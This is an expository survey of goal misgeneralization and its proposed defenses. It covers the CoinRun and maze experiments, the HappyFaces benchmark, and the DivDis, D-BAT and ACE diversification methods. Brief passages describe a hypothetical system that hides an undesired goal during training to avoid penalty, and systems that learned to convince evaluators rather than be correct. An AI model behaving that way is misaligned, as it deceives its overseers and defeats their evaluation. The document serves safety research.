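# Multiple-Hypothesis Training and Concept Extrapolation as Defenses Against Goal Misgeneralization

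## Goals that the training data leave open

A machine learning system can receive correct feedback on every training example and still learn a goal its designers did not intend, because the examples fit several goals equally well. Multiple-hypothesis training is a proposed defense in which the system learns several of those goals at once and looks for new situations in which they conflict. It then asks a person which goal is right, or acts cautiously until somebody answers. Concept extrapolation, a term from the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong and his company Aligned AI, is the wider problem of extending a concept or goal learned in a narrow setting to situations where its defining features no longer occur together.

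### Reward, policy and reward model

Most of the agents in this literature are trained by reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A reward function R sets the reward for every combination of state, action and next state. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, which is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over many runs. Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal for R in an environment if no other policy has a higher expected return there.

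The reward function R shapes the agent's policy during training, but training does not put R into the agent. The resulting policy is a rule for acting that earned a lot of reward in the situations that happened to come up during training.

Sometimes nobody can write R down. No formula identifies helpful answers, for example, so developers collect human judgments and fit a reward model to them. This learned function scores situations and replaces R while the policy trains. A reward model is also learned from a limited set of examples, and several different reward models may fit the same examples. Image classifiers have the same problem, though they learn from labels instead of rewards. They take no actions and cost little to train, so they are convenient for testing the defense.

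### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained on an intended reward R enters an environment that differs in some respect and still acts capably, but earns little by R because it appears to optimize a different reward R', called the proxy goal. The policy looks optimal for both rewards in training, but only for R' in the new environment. In their best-known example, an agent trained on a video game where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level runs past the coin when it is placed elsewhere.

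Whether training can separate the intended goal R from the proxy R' depends on the situations it includes. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) identify game levels in which every policy that is optimal for R' is also optimal for R. These levels never provide a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. The converse need not hold, because a policy that serves R and neglects R' does no harm.

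*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses a stricter condition. R and R' have exactly the same optimal policies throughout training, but somewhere outside training every policy optimal for R' performs very badly according to R. An agent that pursues R' capably everywhere has policies that are optimal for R' in training, and therefore also optimal for R. A training process that may return any capable R-optimizer may thus return this agent, which then performs very badly according to R somewhere outside training. This proves that misgeneralization is possible under the condition, but does not establish how often real training would produce such an agent.

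*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme version in which a system has an undesired goal and is smart enough to know it would be penalized for showing it. In training, it would behave exactly like the system its designers wanted.

Here, "goal" describes a policy's behavior. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of what a policy does in the new environment. One treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward function, and the other treats it as a device running a fixed program. The policy has misgeneralized if the agent explanation makes the observed behavior more probable and reward is low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls this definition semi-formal because it doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

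In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add the requirement that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They do not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

Their main example shows the difference between a wrong goal and a failure of capability. An agent must visit colored spheres in an order it does not know. During training, an expert bot visits them in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. If the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. If they replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully follows it around every obstacle and collects repeated penalties, even though it can observe them. An agent that stood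 still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the retained skill made the outcome worse.

A wrongly written reward is a different fault, usually called specification gaming, reward hacking or goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI systems that learned from feedback on their answers and got better at convincing human evaluators without getting better at being correct. More feedback of that sort would make the problem worse. In the sphere example, by contrast, the reward was right even during the test, and training with some anti-experts would have supplied the missing evidence. If a reward model generalizes wrongly, the policy trained on it has a misspecified reward, so both "misgeneralization" and "misspecification" seem fair labels.

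Langosco and colleagues list two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must track the intended reward in training and diverge from it later. They consider both conditions weak, because nearly every real task meets the first and complex environments contain many proxies. The goal the agent learns then depends mostly on what is easy for the model and training algorithm to learn. A proxy can be easier to learn because it uses simpler features or because it gives reward more often along the way.

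### Two features, four cells

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier meant to tell cows from camels. In all the labelled photographs, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. Two rules therefore get every training label right, one based on the animal and the other on the background.

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | Labelled examples. Both rules answer "cow". | No labelled examples. Animal rule: "cow". Background rule: "camel". |
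| **Camel** | No labelled examples. Animal rule: "camel". Background rule: "cow". | Labelled examples. Both rules answer "camel". |

Two of the four cells are empty, so the photographs have a complete spurious correlation. The two features always agree in the source data (the labelled or rewarded training examples), so it is impossible to tell from the labels which one matters. The correlation would be incomplete if the data included a few photographs of cows on sand.

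In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman retell an apocryphal story of this type, about a vision system trained on photographs of tanks in sunshine and empty forests under cloud. Lee and colleagues recount a documented case from medicine. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain used to treat it, and a standard classifier can learn to detect the drain. It then does worse on the most important cases, patients who have not yet been treated.

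An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal is imperfectly correlated with the right one in training. Shah and colleagues found this with an agent that collects apples in a small grid world while monsters chase it. Shields protect against monsters but give no reward themselves. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, kept hoarding shields in 200-step episodes after the monsters were gone. Their training data contained enough information to distinguish "collect shields" from "collect shields while there are monsters", but agents pursuing the cruder goal still scored well. Lengthening the training episodes to 100 steps fixed the problem.

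Much of the work on spurious correlations gives extra weight to the rare training examples that break the correlation. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) addresses complete spurious correlations, where the training data contain no such examples.

New examples without labels or rewards, called target data, do help. The mix rate is the share of target examples on which the features that agreed in the source data conflict. If 1,000 new photographs include 60 cows on sand and 40 camels on grass, the mix rate is 10%. Because the photographs have no labels, whoever runs the method does not know the mix rate and has to assume or estimate it. At a mix rate of zero, the new photographs provide no more information about the ambiguity than the old ones did. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023)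 uses a "spurious ratio" instead, which falls as conflicts become more common. It is 1 for complete correlation, 0.5 for no correlation and 0 when the two features always conflict.

Without intervention, training is not equally likely to produce each of the two rules. Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient training (the standard method, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its error) to rely on the easiest feature that fits the data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how strong this bias can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They stacked a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle into one image, pairing zeros with automobiles and ones with trucks, so that either half was enough to predict the label. They then shuffled one half at a time among the test images. The networks' accuracy did not change when the vehicles were shuffled but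 fell to chance when the digits were, which showed that the networks had learned nothing usable about the vehicles.

In the same experiments, networks stayed highly confident even when the complex features contradicted the simple one, so a single network's confidence is a poor way to detect a cow on sand. Ordinary ensembles, groups of networks trained separately on the same data, did not remove the bias, because each network relies on the same simple feature. The datasets were built to make the effect visible, and the paper only conjectures that it holds widely. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), which proposes its own remedy, reports that no generic solution is known.

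### The defense in four steps

If repeated training keeps returning the background rule, something has to push the candidates apart. The proposals differ in detail but share a scheme.

1. Fit several candidate goals to the source data. The data must really admit more than one; where a single function fits, Lee and colleagues note, their method finds no diversity. The model must also be able to express the intended goal, since choosing among the candidates cannot bring back a goal that is not there.

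2. Make the candidates differ on target data, usually by adding a penalty for agreement there. This step needs a mix rate above zero and, in practice, some assumption about its size, on which the published methods (DivDis, D-BAT and ACE) part ways. Disagreement by itself is cheap. Take any classifier and build its opposite, which reverses every answer on the target data: the two disagree completely and still look at the same feature. Daniels and colleagues concede that candidates may also come to disagree over features unrelated to the task, provided they still fit the source data.

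3. Detect the disagreement when a new situation arises. The candidates have to run alongside the deployed system, and their conflict has to show before the system does anything irreversible. A classifier can simply wait. An agent in motion may not be able to.

4. Disambiguate, or act cautiously. Choosing takes information that the earlier steps did not have. In the example, one label for one cow in the desert is enough, and it settles how to treat every later photograph too. With more candidates the price rises: a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the field, so singling out one of N takes at least log₂ N answers. Somebody also has to know the answer and be able to understand the question. Caution means preferring actions that all the candidates rate acceptably, which presumes that there are some.

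An agent can also ask for help without keeping a list of candidate goals. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an agent asks a supervisor for help whenever its situation looks unfamiliar. This help gets the agent through that situation, whereas an answer that decides between candidate goals also applies to situations the agent never asked about.

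A selected classifier needs no further training, but for an agent the selected candidate is a reward model, and a policy still has to be trained on it.

### Where the idea came from

The scheme has two origins. One is a 2020 essay by Armstrong, which Daniels and colleagues cite for the term "model splintering". He explained the term two years later in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP. A model splinters when the features or concepts used to define a goal break down, and concept extrapolation means extending the goal to situations where this has happened.

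His examples come mostly from physics. Energy in relativity is not quite the same as energy in Newton's mechanics, but it is the one clear extension of that concept. Temperature can be extended in two ways, as the physicist's quantity or as the feeling of a hot day. A car in a new color is clearly still a car. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argued in *Concept Extrapolation* that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, requires the ability to extend concepts to new situations.

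In the AXRP interview, Armstrong described what his group learned from working with image classifiers, which they took up to get practical experience. In one example, each image shows one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the data contain hundreds, because every curve of every digit predicts the label. The new images determine which features need their own candidate. The split between top and bottom matters if a zero appears above a one, but a different split matters if the left half of a digit changes without the right half. Step two therefore relies heavily on target data.

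The other origin is ordinary machine learning, where the aim was accuracy on unfamiliar data. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, trained a set of similar models on the same examples and penalized them for reacting to the same parts of the input. They also argued that generalizing to new kinds of data takes information beyond ordinary training examples. Lee and colleagues got this extra information from unlabelled target data and a handful of queries.

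The two lines of work differ on the nature of the final choice. The cow photographs have a right answer, which a person can supply. Armstrong, on AXRP, doubted that human values have any true essence to discover. His example of a successful extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the people who wrote the phrase did not intend and might not have chosen if asked.

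## CoinRun agents that run past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game that OpenAI built to measure how well agents cope with levels they have not seen before. A program generates the levels. The agent starts at the left and has to reach a single coin at the far right, which is its only reward. A level ends when the agent gets the coin, dies by touching an obstacle, or reaches 1,000 steps.

OpenAI's own experiments tested skill. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels, and some gap remained at 16,000. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained their agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The terrain and obstacles changed from level to level, but the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end.

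Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, generally without going after the coin. This happened across ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds. In an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran a CoinRun model that other researchers had published, and it ignored the coin too.

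### Counting accidental coins

An agent that runs right will often hit a coin that happens to be on its route. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper from Aligned AI, an ordinary agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. That rate alone does not show whether the agent was pursuing coins.

Langosco and colleagues counted a run as goal misgeneralization only if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. If the agent died or got stuck, they counted a capability failure. They measured capability failures on the training levels and misgeneralization on the random-coin levels, so the two rates are not shares of one total. They also made the coin invisible and recorded how often the agent would have hit it anyway. This gives a baseline failure rate for a policy that ignores the coin.

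Even the agents trained only with the coin at the right-hand end failed somewhat less often than this baseline. The coin apparently influenced them a little, so saying that they "ignore the coin" is a slight exaggeration.

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents, placing the coin randomly in 0% to 20% of the training levels. Misgeneralization dropped sharply at 2%, or about 2,000 of 100,000 levels, and dropped further as the share rose. The paper plots the failure rates but doesn't give exact figures. A commenter on the 2021 write-up, adamShimi, read its plot as showing that 2% cut the failures to about a third.

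The same commenter noticed that capability failures became more common as the coins moved around. He guessed that a few random coins teach the agent that running right is not enough before it is good at anything more complicated. Nobody in the discussion tested this.

Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure and found another easy fix. They placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in the level, so the training data did not have to cover every position where the coin might later appear.

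In the terms used for the cow photographs, both fixes turn a complete spurious correlation into an incomplete one, so ordinary training can then teach the agent to pursue the coin. They only help designers who already suspect that the coin's position matters and can generate rewarded levels in which it varies. Diversification is meant for cases where designers have no such levels.

### Moving right, or moving to the wall

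Instead of "move right", the agent might have learned to head for the tall wall at the end of every level, a proxy goal that also fits this behavior. To separate the two explanations, Langosco and colleagues used a wall that the agent could pass through. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall would not need to continue beyond it, but theirs kept moving right in all 114 trials.

The same agent's critic had learned something closer to "get to the wall". The agent is an actor-critic network, which has two outputs on top of shared layers. The actor picks the next action, and the critic estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its current position onwards. During training, actions that turn out better than the critic predicted become more likely. The critic does not choose actions itself, so it can disagree with the actor without anyone noticing.

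*Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study by Jacob Hilton and others, found that a CoinRun critic seemed to assign value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels where the coin was placed at random, this value mostly disappeared. Hilton objected that they had used the altered levels both to select the network's most important features and to measure the influence of those features, so a coin feature could have kept some influence but missed the selection.

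jbkjr and Langosco tracked the critic's value estimate through one episode and found that it rose much more when the agent was about to reach the end wall than when it was near the coin. Maps of which pixels most affect the estimate also highlighted the end wall more than the coin, although Langosco and colleagues caution that the coin may still matter somewhat.

The 2021 paper concluded that the actor and critic had both learned to favor the proxy over the coin. The 2022 paper distinguishes two proxies, moving right for the actor and reaching the wall at the end of the level for the critic. They are indistinguishable on an ordinary level because moving right leads to the wall.

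One agent therefore need not have one learned goal. Someone who inferred this agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly expected it to stop at the permeable wall. This complicates any attempt to read a goal out of a network, since the critic is the component that looks most like a stored version of the reward.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition avoids the problem by looking only at behavior. Its agent and device explanations give a path τ through the environment the probabilities

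p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

Here R is a possible reward function, d is a fixed program, and η is the weight each has before anyone observes the path.

They calculated both numbers for hand-built paths in a 20-by-20 grid. One type of path goes straight to where the goal used to be, like the CoinRun agent. Another wanders at random and, if it stumbles on the familiar route, follows it. The definition is supposed to count only the first as pursuing a goal, and they report that the experiment validates the definition. For the video games, they used a less formal test, proposing a plausible proxy and checking that the agent behaved accordingly.

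### Corners, colors and keys

CoinRun could have been a special case because "move right" is so easy to learn. Langosco and colleagues therefore built three more environments.

In the first, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is always in the upper right corner during training, and when it appears somewhere else, the mouse still goes to the corner. This habit is harder to learn than running right because the route to the corner differs in every maze.

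The maze agents' reliance on location was also harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. Test performance improved, but to their surprise, the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues had found that spreading the coin over a fifth of the level was enough. Nobody has a rule for how much variety a given task needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used a similar maze to test minimax regret training, which concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score.

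In the second maze, the agent learns to reach a yellow diagonal line that may be anywhere, so position doesn't identify the goal. It then has to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designers intended the goal to be "yellow things" or "lines". Both are reasonable readings of the training data because the reward never distinguished between them.

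*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up study, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze and found that their apparent preference for color over shape came from how they detected the goal. Agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and these agents had learned to detect the goal through just one of them. For example, an agent that relies on the green channel can find the yellow gem but not the red line, because yellow is bright in both red and green while pure red is bright only in red. The choice of channel is arbitrary. Retraining with only the random seed changed could produce a different preference, and some preferences appeared in only about one in 500 agents.

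This makes it hard to discover an agent's likely goals by training it a few times and watching its behavior. A few runs can all produce agents with the same goal even though the next run would produce one with a different goal.

The last environment, keys and chests, has no perfect proxy. The agent collects keys, uses one to open each chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. Training levels have twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limits the reward and collecting them is nearly always a good idea. Test levels have twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still tends to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delays its reward for no benefit. Sometimes it even spends the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

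The proxy here is collecting keys, a means to the intended goal that has become something like a goal itself. adamShimi suggested another description of the agent's goal, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which would predict much the same behavior as long as the agent doesn't get stuck at the inventory.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

All of these experiments explain the learned goal after the fact. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether we can predict what an agent will pursue in new situations from how it was trained.

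Their agents also search small mazes for an object with a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. Some trained on one goal and others on two goals in succession. Combining three colors and four shapes gave 108 agents, and another 190 trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They used every pair from a set of 24 objects, which gave 276 test environments, and ran 100 episodes in each. Some of the objects had colors or shapes that had never been a training goal.

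The agents mostly behaved consistently in these tests, although nothing in training required them to. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score s and assumed that the agent prefers object A to object B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), as in chess ratings. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

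Shape usually had more effect than color, the reverse of the result with the gem and the line. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. These opposite results make a general preference for color or shape seem unlikely. Brown and Young attribute their result to the type of image-processing network they used, which earlier work had found to favor shape.

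Agents also kept their old goals after training on new ones. An agent trained to seek blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training mostly strengthened the preference for that feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses could already find the crosses by their color, so it had little need to learn their shape. It came to prefer red even more, and it preferred crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

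Brown and Young predict such effects by simulating training with ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million. They write an object's features as a list φ and its value to the agent as v = φ · Sw, where w is the ten numbers that change during the simulated training. The fixed matrix S describes how easily the agent learns each feature and how far training on one feature affects the value of another. If the maze contains only one object, the agent reaches it with probability e^v/(1 + e^v). The simulation raises this probability for the training goal until v settles near a fixed level. A second round of training starts from the w produced by the first, so the earlier goal still has an effect.

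With 57 fitted parameters shared by all 298 agents, the method correctly identified the preferred object in 87.71% of cases. Excluding the chance that the agent reaches neither object lowers the figure to 79.03%. A version that considered only the most recent goal scored 77.28% and 71.69%, respectively. Ignoring the order of the goals made little difference on average, though order clearly mattered for some pairs.

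These accuracies are for the agents Brown and Young used to fit the parameters, but the method also worked on training history data it had not been fitted to. Its average error was 0.1532 on the new data, up from 0.1513, compared with 0.3679 for treating every outcome as equally likely. Parameters fitted only to agents with one goal also gave useful predictions for agents with two.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, which is the study's weak point. They argue that the many similar training histories make up for this. That is reasonable for average tendencies, but the gem-and-line follow-up found that agents trained identically except for the seed can have different preferences. A prediction based only on training history would be the same for two such agents.

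## HappyFaces: learning two classifiers from one set of labels

A training history gives only a rough idea of which goal an agent will learn. Diversification avoids having to predict the goal by trying to learn all the likely ones. Aligned AI built the HappyFaces image benchmark to measure how well this works, and introduced it in the 2022 post *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*.

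Every image shows a face with a word across it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word HAPPY and other faces always carry the word SAD. The unlabelled images include all four combinations of expression and word, with no indication of which image has which combination. An algorithm has to produce two classifiers from these two sets, one that sorts images by expression and one that sorts them by text.

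An ordinary network might well learn to read the word, which is more prominent than the expression. That would be a bad mistake if its designers wanted an emotion detector, but correct if they wanted a text reader. An algorithm that has learned both rules can present a smiling face marked SAD for a person to label.

The HappyFaces setup is a simplified version of what Aligned AI ultimately wants. A classifier stands in for an agent with a goal, it retrains once instead of learning continually, and it needs the answer to only one question. The company eventually wants a system that detects the ambiguity from a single image, or even from an image it only predicts it might see.

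### Why 0.75 is close to chance

Aligned AI calls an image "cross-type" if its face and word conflict. An algorithm is more impressive if it works at a low mix rate, meaning that few images in the unlabelled set are cross-type. The benchmark therefore records the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers get more than 90% of the test images right. It also records average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that perfect performance is 1.

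The four combinations are equally common in the test images, so half the images are cross-type. In the other half, the face and the word match, so any classifier that has learned the labels should classify these images correctly. A classifier that guesses on the cross-type images therefore scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An algorithm that learns the text rule twice also averages 0.75, because one copy classifies all the text correctly and the other classifies half the expressions correctly.

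Aligned AI reported that its own method, then unpublished, scored 0.925 at a 10% mix rate. If the method made no mistakes when face and word agreed, it was right about 85% of the time when they conflicted. Its average over mix rates of 0% to 30% was 0.903, about 61% of the way from 0.75 to 1. No algorithm can count on averaging 1, because the range includes a mix rate of 0%.

Aligned AI compared its method with DivDis, the algorithm from *Diversify and Disambiguate*, and noted that DivDis tends to work best at a mix rate of around 50%. This is due to the DivDis loss function.

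### DivDis: make the answers independent

DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads. The heads share the layers that process the image, but each gives its own answer. At each step, the network receives some labelled source images and some unlabelled target images, and training reduces the loss

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ).

Here fᵢ is the i-th head, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights the designers choose. L_xent is the usual classification loss, which makes every head fit the source labels.

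L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the target images:

L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

The sum runs over all pairs of answers, and p(a, b) is the share of target images on which one head answers a and the other answers b. Mutual information measures how much one answer reveals about the other, and it is zero if the answers are statistically independent. If two heads each answer "happy" half the time, it is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree, because each answer determines the other. Reversing another head's answers therefore does not lower the mutual information compared with copying them.

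A head that classifies every target image as "happy" also shares no information with the other heads. L_reg discourages this by penalizing a head if its mix of predictions differs from an expected mix, such as the proportions in the labelled data.

To choose a head after training, DivDis ranks the target images by Σ|fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, the total difference between the heads' predictions. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most of these right. Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels to choose between two heads, though one label was enough on images that combine a digit with a vehicle.

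A person could also label random target images, but most of these labels would be wasted at a low mix rate. If 10% of the images are cross-type, it takes 22 random picks to have a 90% chance of including at least one. A third option, which needs no new labels, is for the person to look at a map of the pixels each head relies on. In the digit-and-vehicle images, these maps highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other.

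The main test in 2022 used Waterbirds-CC, a set of composite pictures in which every labelled waterbird appears over water and every labelled landbird over land. Lee and colleagues scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of four, where it did worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using the same labels to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised its score to only 36.0%, so the improvement came mostly from making the heads differ. Teney and colleagues' method, which makes models react to different parts of the input, scored 33.4% with two models, although they had used up to 96.

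In this test's unlabelled pictures, half the birds of each kind appeared over the "wrong" background. This 50% mix rate happens to be ideal for DivDis.

### The 0.53 bits that should be there

Suppose the mix rate is 10%, as in the HappyFaces result, and both features are balanced. The unlabelled images then divide as follows.

| | Word is HAPPY | Word is SAD |
|---|---|---|
| **Smiling** | 45% | 5% |
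| **Not smiling** | 5% | 45% |

A perfect expression classifier and a perfect text classifier would give answers in exactly these proportions. Each gives either answer half the time, so p(a) p(b) is 0.25 in every cell, and their mutual information is

2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits.

DivDis therefore penalizes even the correct pair of classifiers, because faces and words are related in these images. Another pair can avoid the penalty by misclassifying some of the images.

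For example, if the first head is still the perfect text classifier, the second head must be independent of the text. Out of 100 unlabelled images, 50 carry the word HAPPY, and the second head has to answer "happy" to 25 of these and "sad" to the other 25. Only five of these 50 faces are not smiling, so it must also answer "sad" to 20 smiling faces. It makes another 20 errors on the images with the word SAD. The second head therefore gets 40 of the 100 expressions wrong, but the mutual information is zero, so L_reg adds no penalty.

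This head also has to fit the labelled images, which look much like the ones it gets wrong. A large network may do this by memorizing images or by picking up small differences between the two sets. Training may not find such a solution, and a small λ₁ reduces its advantage, but the wrong pair still has a lower loss than the correct one. At a mix rate of 50%, every cell in the table holds 25% of the images, so the correct pair shares no information and the loss no longer favours the wrong pair.

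### D-BAT: make the answers opposite

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at about the same time. D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, trains its models one after another. The first, h₁, learns from the labelled data in the ordinary way. On HappyFaces, it would probably become a text classifier. The second, h₂, also learns from the labelled data, but its loss includes a penalty for agreeing with h₁ on the target data. For a target image x, the penalty is α times

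A(x) = −log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)],

where p₁(1) is the probability that h₁ gives to "happy", p₂(0) is the probability that h₂ gives to "sad", and so on. The quantity in brackets is the chance that the two models would give different answers if each picked one at random using its own probabilities. If both are 99% sure that a face is happy, A is about 3.9, using natural logarithms. If h₂ is instead 99% sure that the face is sad, A falls to about 0.02.

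Pagliardini and colleagues first tried training the two models together, but found this unstable. HappyFaces illustrates another reason to train them in sequence. Trained together, the models could learn the rules "smiling and marked HAPPY" and "smiling or marked HAPPY", which both fit all the labels and disagree on every cross-type image, but neither is a rule anyone wanted. If h₁ is already a text classifier, only the expression rule fits the labels and contradicts h₁ on every cross-type image.

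D-BAT also assumes a mix rate of 100%, because its loss favors the correct pair only if every target image is cross-type. If 10% of the target images are cross-type, a correct expression classifier agrees with the text classifier on the other 90% and is penalized on all of them. A model that reverses h₁ on every target image incurs almost no penalty.

The paper's proof that D-BAT learns a second feature covers this case, where two features always match in the source data and the target data contain only the combinations missing from the source. Pagliardini and colleagues expected the method to work more broadly, as long as the target data contained the features in different combinations.

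A small α reduces the pressure to disagree where the models should agree. Pagliardini and colleagues used values from 0.000001 to 1 across their experiments. They preferred smaller values when the target data resembled the training data, because too much disagreement could cause h₂ to make mistakes. They also warned that distinguishing source data from target data may be easier for h₂ to learn than another feature. It can then fit the source labels and disagree with h₁ on the target data without learning anything useful.

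In one D-BAT experiment, each image had a handwritten zero or one above a picture of a coat or a dress. The digit and the garment both predicted the label in training, but only the garment did in testing. A model trained the ordinary way got 52.9% of test images right, close to guessing, while the better of the two D-BAT models got 94.8%. When the unlabelled images showed other kinds of clothing instead, this fell to 89.0%, so D-BAT did not need unlabelled examples of the same garments.

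The digits in the test images were random, so they conflicted with the garment about half the time. Pagliardini and colleagues say the unlabelled images for the 94.8% result came from the same distribution. If so, D-BAT can sometimes do well far from its ideal mix rate.

### Which kind of disagreement is right?

The two groups criticized each other's measures of diversity over how they treat a model and its exact opposite. Lee and colleagues rejected plain disagreement because both models in such a pair rely on the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues called mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure to use" because it treats the pair as having no diversity.

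Pagliardini and colleagues supported their argument with an experiment based on one of Lee's. The task is to separate two classes of points on a plane with a straight line. The labelled points occupy two opposite quadrants, so a horizontal line and a vertical line both fit them. With the horizontal line as the first classifier, maximising disagreement produced the correct vertical line, while minimising mutual information produced a diagonal. But their unlabelled points were only in the other two quadrants, where the horizontal and vertical lines disagree. Lee's unlabelled points covered all four quadrants, and there DivDis produced two heads that relied on different features.

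In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues proved that whether D-BAT or DivDis finds the correct line depends on the unlabelled points. They used the same kind of task and trained DivDis's heads in sequence to make the comparison fair. At a mix rate of 100%, D-BAT finds the correct line and DivDis finds the diagonal. At 50%, DivDis finds the correct line, while D-BAT's second classifier reverses every prediction of its first and so gets every labelled point wrong.

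They then tested both methods on the digit-and-vehicle images. Each again did best at its own preferred mix rate, with accuracy up to 30 percentage points lower at other rates. Changing the weight on diversity or training more classifiers did not recover the lost accuracy. Images with digits and clothing gave the same pattern, which is hard to reconcile with D-BAT's 94.8% unless differences in setup or tuning explain the discrepancy.

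These results show that the first stage is less unsupervised than it appears, because a bad guess about the mix rate can badly hurt performance. Daniels and colleagues later proved that the correct classifiers minimize the two losses only under these conditions, and they designed ACE to need only a lower bound on the mix rate.

### Diversity also depends on the network

Even a good match between the loss and the unlabelled data does not guarantee a useful classifier. Benoit and colleagues proved that, for n target images, there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that all fit the labels but are at most 50% accurate. Any two of them agree on at most half the target images. A flexible network can label the target images in a huge number of ways, most of them useless. Diversification works when the network already tends to learn features that people care about.

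Benoit and colleagues therefore compared different network designs and pretraining methods on Waterbirds-CC and on photographs of household and office objects. Using the second-best choice instead of the best one reduced accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. No choice was best on both datasets, and a network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, poorly predicted how well it would do on either one.

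Training more classifiers did not help here either. With its second-best network on Waterbirds-CC, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five. D-BAT stayed at 57.1%. Each score is for the best available classifier, so asking a person better questions to choose among them could not have raised it.

The best network can also change when only the unlabelled data change. Benoit and colleagues constructed two proxy rules that both fit all the training labels for a set of photographs. A simple fully connected network tends to learn the first rule, and ResNet18, a network designed for images, tends to learn the second. When the unlabelled images always contradicted the first rule, D-BAT scored 89.2% with the simple network and 56.7% with ResNet18. When they always contradicted the second rule, it scored 55.4% with the simple network and 77.0% with ResNet18.

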